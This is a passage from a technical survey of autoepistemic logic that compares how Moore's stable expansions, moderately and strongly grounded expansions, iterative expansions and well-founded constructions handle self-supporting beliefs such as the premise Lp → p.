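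Yuan reports a further objection, due to Schwarz, that introducing a name for a belief can make an ungrounded expansion grounded. Suppose we add the premise q ↔ Lp to the self-trust premise, where q is a new atom that serves as a name for Lp. If the agent does not believe p, it derives ¬q, and the expansion is E({¬q}). If it does believe p, it derives q as well, and the expansion is E({p, q}). Neither kernel includes the other, and no stable set containing the premises has a smaller kernel than either. The self-supporting belief in p, which minimality had excluded, is now moderately grounded.

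The agent has learned nothing from the new premise, but the kernel has changed. The definition compares kernels to leave out an agent's beliefs about its own ignorance, because no stable set would be smaller than another if those beliefs were included. Since q names one of those beliefs, it brings that belief back into the comparison.

### Trusting oneself about the repairman

Minimality also does not rule out the expansion in the copier example, where p is "the copier repairman has arrived" and q is "the copier is OK". The premises ¬q and ¬Lp → q have no expansion by themselves, but with Lp → p added they have exactly one, E({p, ¬q}). This expansion is moderately grounded because no smaller belief set is compatible with the premises. ¬q and ¬Lp → q entail Lp, and a consistent stable set that contains Lp also contains p.

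With Lp → p alone, the agent had to assume Lp to arrive at p. Here it deduces Lp from its other premises, so its belief in p is not self-supporting in the same way. Konolige puts the agent's reasoning as "I believe that p, therefore p must be the case." Whether this is warranted depends on why the agent believes p. A person who notices that she expects the repairman today may well be right to trust the expectation, since she probably had a reason for it that she has forgotten. Konolige's agent has no forgotten reasons, because its beliefs all come from its premises, and these bear on the repairman only through the agent's own belief about him.

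Suppose the agent begins with no opinion about the repairman, and the copier is in fact broken. Then ¬Lp → q is false, since ¬Lp is true and q is false. The broken copier is evidence against that premise, so the sensible response would be to give it up. The agent instead makes the premise true by coming to believe that the repairman has arrived, though he may not have. So even a moderately grounded belief, derived from premises without any assumption about itself, can be unwarranted if the self-trust premise is unwarranted.

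### Minimal knowledge

In 1985, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proposed a related account of what an agent knows if someone has told it only α. Their answer is the stable set containing α whose kernel is included in the kernel of every other stable set containing α, if such a set exists. Their account keeps minimality but drops Moore's requirement that each belief follow from the premises and facts about what the agent believes.

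The single premise Lp has no expansion under Moore's definition, but Halpern and Moses accept E({p}), the smallest consistent stable set that contains Lp. Their answer is reasonable if L stands for knowledge, since knowing p implies that p is true. It is less reasonable if L stands for belief, because an informant can truthfully tell the agent that it believes p when p is false.

Under minimal knowledge, the copier agent reaches its conclusion about the repairman even without the self-trust premise, because E({p, ¬q}) is the smallest consistent stable set containing ¬q and ¬Lp → q. Adding that premise, Lp → p, makes no difference because every stable set already contains it. But the account has trouble with defaults. The stable sets containing ¬Lp → q include two minimal ones, E({p}) and E({q}), so there is no smallest one. Halpern and Moses call such a premise *dishonest*, meaning that an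 agent cannot know it and nothing more. Moore's definition gives the expected answer, E({q}).

Moderate groundedness amounts to this kind of minimality when the agent trusts itself about everything. If the premises A include Lφ → φ for every φ, each belief can support itself, so every stable set containing A passes Moore's test. The moderately grounded expansions of A are therefore exactly the minimal stable sets containing A.

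Later authors kept the idea of minimizing but applied it differently. In *Minimal Knowledge Problem*, Schwarz and Truszczynski (1994) proposed a new way to minimize knowledge, using models that represent both knowledge and belief. Suchenek (2011) based the semantics of autoepistemic logic on minimal expansions and proved it equivalent to one based on maximal sets of possible worlds. An agent with fewer beliefs about the world regards more worlds as possible.

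### The cost of checking

An agent cannot tell from its belief set alone whether that set is moderately grounded. It also has to consider belief sets it does not hold, and Eiter and Gottlob show how much computation this takes.

Even comparing the kernels of two expansions is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as recognizing tautologies. The proof uses the premises {Lp → p, ¬Lp → φ}, where φ is a satisfiable formula that does not contain p. The expansions are E({p}) and E({φ}). The kernel of E({φ}) is included in that of E({p}) exactly when p entails φ. Since φ does not contain p, this entailment holds only if φ is a tautology. The agent must therefore establish that φ is a tautology before it can reject its self-supporting belief in p on grounds of minimality.

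Deciding whether an expansion is moderately grounded is harder still: it is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above coNP. The hardness proof includes a self-trust premise for each of the atoms y₁, …, yₘ and starts from an expansion that contains all m atoms and one more. The possible rivals correspond to the 2ᵐ subsets of the yᵢ that could be believed. A rival contains the premises if a certain formula F is unsatisfiable when the believed atoms are set to true and the rest to false. The expansion is moderately grounded only if every rival fails, which means that F is satisfiable for each of the 2ᵐ choices.

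The table shows how this affects the main reasoning problems for finite premise sets. Each problem is complete for the class listed.

| Kind of expansion | Does one exist? | Is φ in at least one? | Is φ in all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's stable expansions | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Parsimonious | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ | Π₃ᵖ |
| Moderately grounded | Σ₃ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ | Π₃ᵖ |
| Moderately grounded, premises in normal form | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |

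Moore's expansions are already hard to compute, because there can be exponentially many candidates and each one requires tests of logical consequence. Checking that a candidate is minimal also requires a search through the alternatives to it. No efficient translation can reduce reasoning with moderately grounded expansions to reasoning with Moore's unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

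The last row concerns premises in a normal form without nested L's. Each premise is a disjunction of one L-free sentence with any number of sentences Lφ or ¬Lψ, where φ and ψ are L-free. The self-trust premise, ¬Lp ∨ p, already has this form. With such premises, the agent can solve a simpler problem instead of searching for smaller rivals. It adds sentences stating that it believes nothing new about the world and has given up at least one of its present beliefs, then checks whether any consistent stable set contains both the premises and the added sentences. This check is in NP. Other premises can be rewritten in normal form, but the result may be exponentially longer.

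These results challenge the idea that moderate groundedness suits an ideally introspective agent. An agent with perfect introspection knows exactly which sentences it believes. But to find out whether it needed to believe them, it still has to solve a problem in Π₂ᵖ, and probably no short certificate stored with its beliefs could prove that they are minimal.

*On the Parameterized Complexity of Default Logic and Autoepistemic Logic* (2011) shows that deciding whether a set of premises has a stable expansion in Moore's sense is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is treewidth, a measure of how far the structure of the premises is from a tree. For any fixed treewidth, the running time is polynomial in the size of the premises, with an exponent that does not depend on the treewidth. The theorem does not address the search for smaller stable sets that moderate groundedness requires.

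## Strongly grounded and iterative expansions: deriving p before believing it

Marek and Truszczyński proposed restricting the derivation instead of comparing finished belief sets. Their definition makes the derivation-order standard precise by allowing the agent to assume its disbeliefs while requiring it to derive its beliefs.

### Building a belief set in stages

To test a candidate belief set T against a premise set A, the agent builds a series of stages:

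- Stage 0 contains everything that follows by propositional logic from A together with ¬Lφ for each φ not in T.
- Stage n+1 contains everything that follows from stage n together with Lφ for each φ in stage n.

T is an *iterative expansion* of A if the stages together contain exactly the sentences in T. The step from φ to Lφ is necessitation, so the definition amounts to one equation:

T = Cn_N(A ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T}).

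Here N is the modal logic that has necessitation but no axioms about L.

Suppose the only premise is Lp → p and the candidate is E(∅). Stage 0 contains ¬Lp, because p is not in E(∅). The premise follows from ¬Lp, so it adds nothing. Stage 1 adds L¬Lp, and later stages add the more deeply nested beliefs. The stages produce exactly E(∅), so it is an iterative expansion. E(∅) is an iterative expansion of any premise set it contains, because its kernel contains only tautologies, and once the stages include the kernel of a stable set, they also reach its nested beliefs.

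Now suppose the candidate is E({p}). Stage 0 contains the premise and assumptions such as ¬Lq and ¬L¬p. To derive p from the premise, the agent needs Lp, but it can add Lp only after deriving p.

To check that there is no roundabout derivation, we can use a truth assignment that makes p and Lp false and, for every other sentence φ, makes Lφ true exactly when φ is in E({p}). The premise and all the assumptions are true under this assignment, so everything in stage 0 is true too. Since p is false, it is not in stage 0. Stage 1 adds Lφ only for sentences φ in stage 0, so it does not add Lp, and everything it does add is true. So p is not in stage 1 either, and the same argument applies to every later stage. E({p}) is therefore not an iterative expansion.

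Every iterative expansion is a stable expansion in Moore's sense. Marek and Truszczyński prove that the two notions coincide when every premise has an L-free conclusion and only conditions of the form ¬Lψ. Both stable expansions of Moore's pair {¬La → b, ¬Lb → a} are therefore iterative. If the premises instead have only conditions of the form Lφ, with φ L-free, there is exactly one iterative expansion, and its kernel is contained in the kernel of every stable set that contains the premises. This result applies to Lp → p and to longer loops such as {La → b, Lb → a}. Marek and Truszczyński compare such premises to Horn clauses in logic programming, which are rules without negation that a program can apply repeatedly until nothing new follows.

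In *Modal nonmonotonic logics*, Marek, Shvarts and Truszczyński give a finite test similar to the test of full choices for Moore's expansions. The main difference is that the agent must derive φ in N for each Lφ it accepts, using only the premises and the negations of the sentences it rejects. If the only premise is Lp → p, the agent can reject Lp but can't accept it, because it would then have to prove p from Lp → p alone.

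### McDermott and Doyle's scheme

The equation for iterative expansions is one case of a general scheme due to McDermott and Doyle:

T = Cn_S(A ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T}),

where S can be any modal logic. McDermott and Doyle first took S to be propositional logic without necessitation. That choice gave the premises {p, ¬Lp} a consistent solution. With necessitation, stage 1 contains Lp, which contradicts ¬Lp, so they no longer have one. The agent thus regains insight into its own positive beliefs, which was Moore's reason for adding them as assumptions, but it cannot use that insight to derive those same beliefs.

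McDermott showed in 1982 that strengthening S can only add expansions, as long as S stays within S5, the logic that adds the schema Lφ → φ to K45. Every stable set already contains all the theorems of S5, so a stronger logic gives the agent more ways to derive the sentences in T without letting it derive any sentence outside T.

Strengthening S to KD45, which is K45 with the further axiom Lφ → ¬L¬φ, gives back Moore's logic. The consistent expansions of KD45 are exactly Moore's. In the short proof by Marek and colleagues, the agent may assume ¬L¬Lφ for every φ in a consistent stable set T and infer Lφ by axiom 5 before it has derived φ. This gives it all of Moore's positive assumptions.

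Conversely, the axioms of KD45 add nothing to Moore's equation, because every instance of them follows from the agent's assumptions about what it believes. The proof uses only axiom 5 to recover the positive assumptions, so every logic between the one with only axiom 5 and KD45 gives the same expansions.

It is tempting to blame the self-trust premise when such an agent ends up believing p, but self-trust alone is harmless here. S4 has the axioms K and 4 together with Lφ → φ for every φ. An agent that reasons in S4 from no premises trusts itself about everything, and yet its only expansion is E(∅). In S5, which also has axiom 5, every consistent stable set is an expansion of the empty premise set. Arbitrary self-supporting beliefs therefore require both self-trust and a way to infer Lφ from the absence of ¬Lφ. (S could also be the provability logic GL, but GL is not contained in S5, so these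 results do not cover it.)

General self-trust can still make a difference when a premise mentions it. One such premise is L(Lp → p) → p, which means "if I believe that I can trust myself about p, then p". In the logic T, which has K and Lφ → φ as axioms, the agent starts with Lp → p, obtains L(Lp → p) by necessitation, and concludes p. In N, the premise has no expansion. An agent that did not believe p would have ¬Lp and could derive Lp → p, then L(Lp → p), and then p. But if it believes p, it may not assume ¬Lp, and it has no other way to derive Lp → p without first deriving p.

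Making necessitation a rule also matters. Marek and Truszczyński consider a weaker notion, later called a *strict expansion*, which replaces the rule with the conditional φ → Lφ for each φ in T. The self-trust premise still gives no support to p, because the truth assignment used above makes all these conditionals true. But the rule and the conditionals give different results for the premises {La → b, L(a → b) → a} and the candidate E({a, b}). With the conditionals, the agent has a → La, so it can use La → b to derive a → b. It can then infer L(a → b), and from that a and b. With the rule, it cannot start, because it cannot derive La until it has derived a. The conditional a → La lets the agent reason from a belief in a that it has not yet justified, and is available only because the candidate already contains a.

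### Premises as default rules

Raymond Reiter's default logic handles the same kind of reasoning with inference rules. A default has the form α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ and lets the agent infer γ once it has derived α, if each βᵢ is consistent with its final set of beliefs. To test a set S of L-free beliefs, the agent starts with the consequences of its facts. At each stage, it adds the conclusion of every default whose α it has derived and whose βᵢ are all consistent with S. If this process produces exactly S, then S is an *extension*.

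Konolige translated each default into the premise

Lα ∧ ¬L¬β₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬L¬βₙ → γ.

Translated into default logic, the self-trust premise Lp → p becomes the rule "from p, infer p", with no consistency condition. The agent can apply this rule only after deriving p, so the rule adds nothing. Denecker and colleagues call it "rather useless". A default theory containing only this rule has one extension, consisting of the tautologies, whereas Lp → p has two expansions in Moore's logic. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* gives a less trivial example of the same disagreement, Lp ∧ ¬L¬q → p, which also has two expansions although the corresponding default theory has one extension.

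The disagreement arises because Reiter checks α against what the agent has derived so far, while Moore's equation checks it against the finished belief set. If Reiter's construction also checked α against the finished set, it would give what Marek and Truszczyński call *weak extensions*. These match Moore's expansions exactly under Konolige's translation.

Georg Gottlob later found a correct translation from default logic into Moore's logic, so Moore's logic can represent Reiter's stricter requirement on derivations. He also proved that no correct translation can be modular, which would mean translating each default separately from the rest of the theory.

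Konolige introduced strongly grounded expansions to pick out those that match Reiter's extensions. His 1988 definition was faulty, but he published a correct one in 1989, and Marek and Truszczyński found one independently. Their version applies to premises of the form Lα₁ ∧ … ∧ Lαₘ ∧ ¬Lβ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Lβₙ → γ, where γ is L-free. A premise is *generating* for T if T contains every αᵢ and no βⱼ. T is *strongly grounded* if the stages produce T when they start from the generating premises alone.

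For Lp → p, this gives the same answer as before. E(∅) does not contain p, so no premise is generating, and the stages produce E(∅). For E({p}), the premise is generating, but the agent cannot derive p from it. In general, every strongly grounded expansion is iterative. Under Konolige's translation, the strongly grounded expansions correspond exactly to Reiter's extensions.

### Cases that separate the notions

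The two notions give the same result for the self-trust premise alone, but they can give different results when it is combined with other premises or written in another form. The table compares them with Moore's expansions and moderately grounded expansions.

| Premises | Moore | Moderately grounded | Iterative | Strongly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lp → p | E(∅), E({p}) | E(∅) | E(∅) | E(∅) |
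| Lp → p, ¬Lp → p | E({p}) | E({p}) | E({p}) | none |
| Lp → q, L(Lp → q) → a | E({a}) | E({a}) | E({a}) | E({a}) |
| ¬Lp → q, L(¬Lp → q) → p | E({p}) | E({p}) | E({p}) | none |
| ¬L¬Lp → p | E(∅), E({p}) | E(∅) | E(∅), E({p}) | E(∅), E({p}) |

The set {Lp → p, ¬Lp → p} is equivalent to p in propositional logic. Its iterative expansion is therefore E({p}), with p in stage 0. But when the agent believes p, only Lp → p is a generating premise, and it cannot yield p by itself. E({p}) is therefore not strongly grounded, though it would be if the only premise were p. Marek and Truszczyński regard this dependence on how the premises are written as a serious defect.

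Whether it is a defect depends on what the premises are. If they are statements about the world, they cover both the case where the agent believes p and the case where it doesn't, so the agent can conclude p without first working out which case holds. The belief also doesn't have to make its own premise true, because if ¬Lp → p is true while the agent has no opinion about p, then p is already true. The iterative result is then correct. But if the premises are inference rules, the agent cannot reason by cases. "From p, infer p" adds nothing, and "if p is not among your beliefs, infer p" no longer applies once the agent believes p. Default logic treats the premises as rules and gives no extension.

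Marek and Truszczyński also object that strong grounding drops premises that the agent may need. Their example is {Lp → q, L(Lp → q) → a}. The agent has Lp → q as a premise, so it can infer L(Lp → q) by necessitation and conclude a. But they argue that E({a}) is not strongly grounded, because it does not contain p and Lp → q is therefore not a generating premise.

The example does not work under their own definition. Since p is not in E({a}), the agent may assume ¬Lp, which entails the dropped premise Lp → q, and can then derive a as before. The same is true whenever a premise drops out because it requires belief in some α that the agent does not believe, since ¬Lα entails the premise.

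The objection does succeed if the dropped premise has a condition ¬Lβ and the agent believes β. An example is {¬Lp → q, L(¬Lp → q) → p}. Starting from both premises, the agent applies necessitation to ¬Lp → q and concludes p, so E({p}) is an iterative expansion. But ¬Lp → q is not generating for E({p}), and the agent can recover it only by deriving Lp or q. It cannot derive Lp without first deriving p, and it cannot derive q. These premises therefore have no strongly grounded expansion, although the agent's derivation of p was not circular.

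Marek and Truszczyński fix this by keeping iterative expansions and changing how defaults are translated into premises. They translate the consistency condition on β as ¬LL¬β instead of ¬L¬β, so the rules "from p, infer p" and "if p is not among your beliefs, infer p" become Lp → p and ¬LLp → p. In N, ¬LLp is not equivalent to ¬Lp, so the agent can no longer combine the premises to derive p. The premises therefore have no iterative expansion, just as the default theory has no extension. Marek and Truszczyński prove that, under this translation, iterative expansions match Reiter's extensions for every default theory.

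In effect, the extra L distinguishes what the agent has derived so far from what its finished belief set contains. *Implementing Default and Autoepistemic Logics via the Logic of GK* (2014) describes a logic that makes this distinction with two operators instead of a single L, using K for the condition α and A for the consistency conditions.

### Self-trust in a nested form

Iterative expansions have their own weakness, which appears with the premise ¬L¬Lp → p. For a consistent agent with perfect introspection, not believing ¬Lp amounts to believing p. The premise therefore indirectly expresses self-trust about p.

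The candidate E({p}) does not contain ¬Lp, so the agent may assume ¬L¬Lp and derive p at stage 0. If the candidate is E(∅), the agent assumes ¬Lp, infers L¬Lp, and has no reason to believe p. Both candidates are iterative expansions, and both are also strongly grounded if the conditions of premises may contain L. So a requirement on the order of derivation does not exclude a self-supporting belief if the premise allows the agent to assume ¬L¬Lp in place of Lp.

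Marek and Truszczyński prove that every iterative expansion is moderately grounded when the sentences under L in the premises are L-free. The converse fails for {¬Lp → q, Lp → p}.

One response is to ban premises with nested L's. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013), for example, assumes that each premise is already in Konolige's normal form, which has no nested L's, because any other premise can be rewritten in that form using the axioms of K45. But N lacks those axioms, so the rewriting can change which expansions are iterative. For a consistent agent, it turns ¬L¬Lp → p back into Lp → p, and E({p}) is then no longer iterative.

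Konolige replied by restricting the assumptions to L-free φ, as in the K45 equation for moderate groundedness. In these *ideally grounded* logics, the agent has to derive ¬L¬Lp. His weakest system does this with a rule called Fill, which lets the agent infer ¬Lμ if μ would commit it to a disjunction and it has already established that it rejects every disjunct. To obtain ¬L¬Lp from the premise ¬L¬Lp → p, the agent would first have to establish Lp, which requires p. E({p}) is therefore not ideally grounded, and only E(∅) remains.

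For premises without nested L's, this system lies between strong and moderate groundedness. It accepts E({p}) for {Lp → p, ¬Lp → p} because it lets the agent reason by cases. But it is sensitive to wording in another way. Replacing Lp with L(p ∧ p) in the first conditional gives {L(p ∧ p) → p, ¬Lp → p}, which has no expansion in this system, because propositional logic treats Lp and L(p ∧ p) as unrelated atoms and the agent cannot combine the conditionals.

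Iterative expansions have the same sensitivity. They stay the same when the agent's premises are replaced with ones equivalent in propositional logic, but Lp and L(p ∧ p) are not equivalent in that logic. Adding axiom K removes this particular difference by connecting the two formulas. Konolige instead uses the difference, translating the condition α of a default as L(α ∧ α). This blocks the unwanted reasoning by cases and gives an exact match with Reiter's extensions without having to select generating premises.

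Niemelä (1991), in *Constructive Tightly Grounded Autoepistemic Reasoning*, took a more procedural approach, in which the agent considers sentences one at a time in some order. For each sentence φ, it adds Lφ if φ follows from the premises and its introspective beliefs so far, and ¬Lφ otherwise. If it later derives φ after adding ¬Lφ, that order fails. With the premise Lp → p, the agent can never add Lp, because p does not follow when it considers p.

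With the premise ¬L¬Lp → p, the result depends on the order in which the agent considers sentences. If it considers ¬Lp before p, it finds that ¬Lp does not yet follow, adds ¬L¬Lp, and derives p. A stricter version prevents this by making the agent consider φ before any sentence that contains Lφ. The agent then considers p first, adds ¬Lp and then L¬Lp, and arrives at E(∅). The stricter version includes default logic as a special case. Deciding whether a finite premise set has such an expansion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for Moore's expansions.

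### Giving a belief a name

The renaming objection that Yuan reports comes from Schwarz's *Bounding Introspection in Nonmonotonic Logic* (1992). The objection succeeds against moderate groundedness, which allows the self-supporting belief in p once the agent also has the premise q ↔ Lp.

This happens because of how Konolige restricts assumptions. The agent may not assume ¬L¬Lp, because ¬Lp contains L, but it may assume ¬L¬q. In K45, the definition of q lets it infer ¬L¬Lp from ¬L¬q, and axiom 5 then gives Lp. The definition of q therefore lets the agent derive what the restriction was supposed to stop it from assuming.

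Iterative expansions do not have this problem. With the premises {Lp → p, q ↔ Lp}, p never appears in the stages for E({p, q}), because a truth assignment can make p, q and Lp all false without violating the premises or the assumptions. The only iterative expansion is E({¬q}), in which the agent believes neither p nor ¬p.

The same holds for any premises that do not already contain q. Suppose the agent has derived a q-free sentence using q ↔ Lp. If we replace q with Lp throughout the derivation, the definition becomes the tautology Lp ↔ Lp, and each application of propositional logic or necessitation remains correct. An assumption ¬Lφ becomes ¬Lφ′, where φ′ is φ with Lp in place of q. This assumption is still legitimate, because a stable set that contains the definition contains φ′ only if it also contains φ. The agent could therefore have derived the sentence without introducing q.

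Strong grounding is more vulnerable if the name also replaces Lp in the premises. The set {Lp → p, ¬Lp → p} has no strongly grounded expansion. Rewriting it with q gives {q → p, ¬q → p, Lp → q, ¬Lp → ¬q}, and the last two premises define q as Lp. Since q → p and ¬q → p contain no belief conditions, they are always generating premises, and together they yield p. Necessitation then gives Lp, and Lp → q gives q, so E({p, q}) is strongly grounded.

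Konolige's weakest system and Niemelä's stricter ordering can also fail to exclude the self-supporting belief when a premise has a nested condition. With {¬L¬Lp → p, q ↔ Lp}, Konolige's agent may assume ¬L¬q. It knows that ¬Lp implies ¬q, so Fill gives ¬L¬Lp, and p follows. If q also replaces Lp in the first premise, giving ¬L¬q → p, Niemelä's agent may consider ¬q before p because ¬q contains no L. It then adds ¬L¬q and derives p. Both methods rely on treating nested sentences differently, and q expresses Lp without nesting.

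Yuan attributes the problem to how these logics handle positive introspection, and proposes that an agent should obtain Lp only by necessitation, as it does in N. This answers Schwarz's objection for Lp → p but does not help with ¬L¬Lp → p, where N allows the self-supporting belief even before anyone introduces a name.

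## Building beliefs up from ignorance

We need a finished belief set before we can apply Moore's test, compare kernels or build the stages of an iterative expansion. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (1998), in *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*, proposed a procedure that doesn't need one. The agent starts undecided about every possible world and decides about them step by step, relying only on what it has already decided.

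### Worlds without a verdict

In a *partial belief state*, each world is possible, impossible or undecided. A sentence Lφ then has one of three values:

- Lφ is true if φ is true in every world that is possible or undecided.
- Lφ is false if φ is false in some possible world.
- Otherwise, Lφ is unknown.

The other connectives follow Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, in which a compound sentence has a definite value only if the known values of its parts determine one. For example, a conditional with a true consequent is true even if its antecedent is unknown. A world becomes possible once every premise is true in it, and impossible once some premise is false in it. Settling more worlds can make an unknown value definite but cannot change a definite one, so the agent never has to reclassify a settled world.

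The 1998 paper illustrates this with the premise Lp → q. At first Lp is unknown, but the premise is true in the two worlds where q is true, so they become possible. In one of these, p is false, so Lp becomes false. The premise is then true in the other two worlds as well, so all four worlds are possible and the agent's beliefs are E(∅), the only expansion of this premise.

With Lp → p, the same procedure stops before it has classified every world. If p is the only atom, there are two worlds. The premise is true in the world with p, so that world becomes possible. In the world with ¬p, the premise is true only if Lp is false. Lp is false only if p is false in some possible world, and the only candidate is this same world, so the agent can't determine whether it is possible. The agent has established that it does not believe ¬p, but not whether it believes p.

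This is the *Kripke–Kleene construction*. If it makes Lφ true, then φ is in every stable expansion, and if it makes Lφ false, then φ is in none. A program can therefore use it to avoid searching through all the expansions. Computing its result takes only polynomially many tests of propositional satisfiability, which is easier, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, than finding an expansion. For Lp → p, it leaves open whether p is believed, which is exactly what the two expansions disagree on.

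### Ignorance by default

In their later work, Denecker and colleagues describe Moore's test as a one-step derivation. The agent guesses a complete belief state and applies the operator D once to check the guess. Both E(∅) and E({p}) pass the test.

The *well-founded construction* starts without a guess, like Kripke–Kleene, but allows one more kind of step. The agent may pick some undecided worlds and suppose that they are all possible. If every premise is then true in each of them, the agent keeps the supposition. With Lp → p, the agent supposes that the world with ¬p is possible. This makes Lp false, so the premise is true in that world and the agent keeps the supposition. Both worlds are now possible, and the result is E(∅).

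The opposite supposition, that the world with ¬p is impossible, would also have confirmed itself. Lp would then be true, which would make the premise false in that world and so rule the world out. The construction treats the two suppositions differently on the principle that a belief needs a justification but ignorance does not.

The *stable construction* applies the same principle to a candidate belief state. It accepts the candidate's possible worlds as possible and leaves every other world undecided. The agent must then rule out all the undecided worlds, one after another, by finding premises that are false in them. For E({p}), it must rule out the world with ¬p. But while that world is undecided, Lp is unknown, which leaves the premise Lp → p unknown there too, and the agent cannot rule the world out. For E(∅), every world is already possible, so there is nothing to rule out. The only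 *stable extension* of Lp → p is therefore E(∅).

Stable extensions correspond to Reiter's extensions in default logic under Konolige's translation. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* also shows that every stable extension is minimal among Moore's expansions. If the well-founded construction settles every world, its result is the only stable extension.

The table gives the results for several premise sets. "Open" means that the construction leaves some worlds undecided.

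| Premises | Moore | Kripke–Kleene | Well-founded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lp → p | E(∅), E({p}) | open | E(∅) | E(∅) |
| ¬Lp → p | none | open | open | none |
| ¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p | E({p}), E({q}) | open | open | E({p}), E({q}) |
| ¬Lp → q, Lp → p | E({p}), E({q}) | open | E({q}) | E({q}) |
| ¬L¬Lp → p | E(∅), E({p}) | open | E(∅) | E(∅) |

Minimality ruled out neither of the two expansions of {¬Lp → q, Lp → p}. The well-founded construction selects E({q}), because the agent can suppose that the world where only q is true is possible. That makes Lp false, so the agent has to believe q.

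The nested premise ¬L¬Lp → p allowed E({p}) as an iterative expansion because the agent could assume ¬L¬Lp. Here the agent cannot assume it, because L¬Lp is unknown as long as Lp is. Using q as a name for Lp, as in {Lp → p, q ↔ Lp}, does not bring back the self-supporting belief either. The agent supposes that the two worlds where q is false are possible, which makes Lp false and rules out the worlds where q is true.

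The two devices together still allow a belief to support itself. In the theory {¬L¬q → p, q ↔ Lp}, q replaces Lp inside the nested condition, and E({p, q}) is a stable extension. Its only possible world contains q, so the agent can assume ¬L¬q and derive p. The well-founded construction leaves every world undecided.

### The theory's own theorems

The preference for ignorance needs a defence, since Moore's agent has no such preference. Denecker and colleagues defend it by giving Lp a more definite meaning, "this theory entails p", where "this theory" is the set of premises in which Lp occurs. A premise such as Lr ∧ ¬Ls → p then works as a rule for inferring p when r is a theorem and s is not. They call this view *autotheoremhood* and trace it to Moore's description of such premises as rules about theorems and non-theorems.

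On this reading, Lp → p is the rule that if p is a theorem, p holds. It has no condition of the form ¬Ls, so it is one of the rules that Moore thought safe to apply step by step. This rule never applies, because p would already have to be a theorem. So p is not a theorem, and the second expansion conflicts with Moore's own account of what such rules mean.

This argument has a mathematical counterpart. If L occurs only in conditions such as Lr, then D is monotone, meaning that adding beliefs about the world to a belief state never removes any from the result. Applying D repeatedly from total ignorance therefore leads to a least fixed point, which the well-founded construction also produces. For Lp → p, total ignorance is already that fixed point. E({p}) is also a fixed point, but it lies above the least one, and no sequence of rule applications reaches it.

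I think this argument is convincing for theorems, because a theorem needs a derivation, but it does not show that every agent should reason this way. Denecker and colleagues accept that Moore's definition may suit an agent whose confidence in a belief helps to justify that confidence. The reading also does not turn L into the provability operator of arithmetic, because the construction itself determines whether Lp is true.

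### The truth-teller

Philosophers of truth study a similar puzzle. The *liar*, "This sentence is false", is true if it is false and false if it is true. The *truth-teller*, "This sentence is true", has the opposite problem, because we can consistently call it either true or false. Denecker and colleagues compare the liar to ¬Lp → p, which has no expansion, and the truth-teller to Lp → p, which has two.

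In Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, the truth-teller has no definite truth value. The Kripke–Kleene construction likewise leaves open whether an agent with the premise Lp → p believes p, and it gives the same partial state for ¬Lp → p. In 1997, Melvin Fitting used the well-founded construction to refine Kripke's theory so that as few sentences as possible are true, which makes the truth-teller false. In autoepistemic logic, this construction also distinguishes the two premises. With Lp → p, the agent may suppose that the world where p is false is possible. With ¬Lp → p, that supposition makes the premise false in that world, so the agent has to drop the supposition.

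Denecker and colleagues see no comparably strong argument for calling the truth-teller false. A sentence can be true without anyone having derived it, so the lack of a derivation does not count against its truth as it does against a supposed theorem. The same construction is therefore better motivated for theorems than for truth.

### A mistake that keeps itself alive

When Moore's operator D is monotone, we can avoid undecided worlds by starting from total ignorance and applying D until the beliefs stop changing. A condition such as ¬Lp can make this method fail. Denecker and colleagues give the example {p, ¬Lp → q, Lq → q}. Since p is a premise, the agent should believe p and never use ¬Lp → q. Nothing else supports q, so the intended belief set is E({p}).

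Iterating D gives a different result. In the initial state the agent believes neither p nor q, so ¬Lp is true. D therefore returns the single world where p and q are both true. At the next application Lp is true, so ¬Lp → q no longer supports q. But Lq is also true, so q still follows from Lq → q. The iteration ends at E({p, q}).

Without Lq → q, the second application of D would make the world with p and ¬q possible again, and the agent would correct its mistake by giving up its belief in q. The self-trust premise preserves the error after the original reason for it has gone, although it did not produce the error. An observer who saw only the final beliefs could not tell that q once had other support.

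The well-founded construction avoids the error by not treating "not yet derived" as "not believed":

1. The worlds with ¬p are impossible, because p is a premise. The world with p and q is possible, because all three premises are true in it whatever the agent believes.
2. Only the world with p and ¬q is undecided. Since p is true there too, Lp is true, and ¬Lp → q causes no difficulty in that world.
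3. Lq is still unknown. The agent supposes that the undecided world is possible, which makes Lq false and all the premises true there. The supposition stands, and the result is E({p}).

Without Lq → q, the agent can settle the last world at step 2, and Kripke–Kleene is enough. The default in favor of ignorance matters only for the premise that lets q support itself.

### Reasoning by cases about one's own beliefs

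These results depend on how unknown values combine. For example, the antecedent of the premise (Lp ∨ ¬Lp) → p is a tautology, so in classical logic the premise is equivalent to p. But in Kleene's logic, if Lp is unknown, then so are ¬Lp and the disjunction. The world where p is false therefore stays undecided, even in the well-founded construction, and there is no stable extension.

The alternative, *supervaluation*, evaluates each premise under every way of completing the partial belief state. A premise is true if it is true under every completion, false if it is false under every completion, and unknown otherwise. Lp ∨ ¬Lp is true under every completion, so the premise is false in the world where p is false. The agent rules out that world and believes p.

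Supervaluation gives no extra support to the self-trust premise by itself. In the world where p is false, Lp → p is false if the agent believes p and true if it doesn't, so its value is still unknown.

*Ultimate approximations in nonmonotonic knowledge representation systems* develops this approach for any operator and calls the constructions "ultimate" because they use the most precise approximation available. They can settle more questions than the Kleene versions, but they take more computation. Denecker and colleagues think the choice matters little in practice, since they know of no realistic premises that require this sort of reasoning by cases. But their own reading of L seems to favor supervaluation, because a theory that contains both Lp → p and ¬Lp → p entails p in classical logic, and it would be strange to deny that p is one of its theorems.

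### Grounded fixpoints

Bogaerts, Vennekens and Denecker (2014), in *Grounded Fixpoints*, found a way to exclude self-support without undecided worlds or a third truth value. Their definition applies to any operator O on a lattice, which is an ordered collection where any two elements x and v have a greatest common lower bound, x ∧ v. If the elements are sets of facts, x ∧ v contains the facts that x and v share. An element x is *grounded* if it satisfies this condition for every v:

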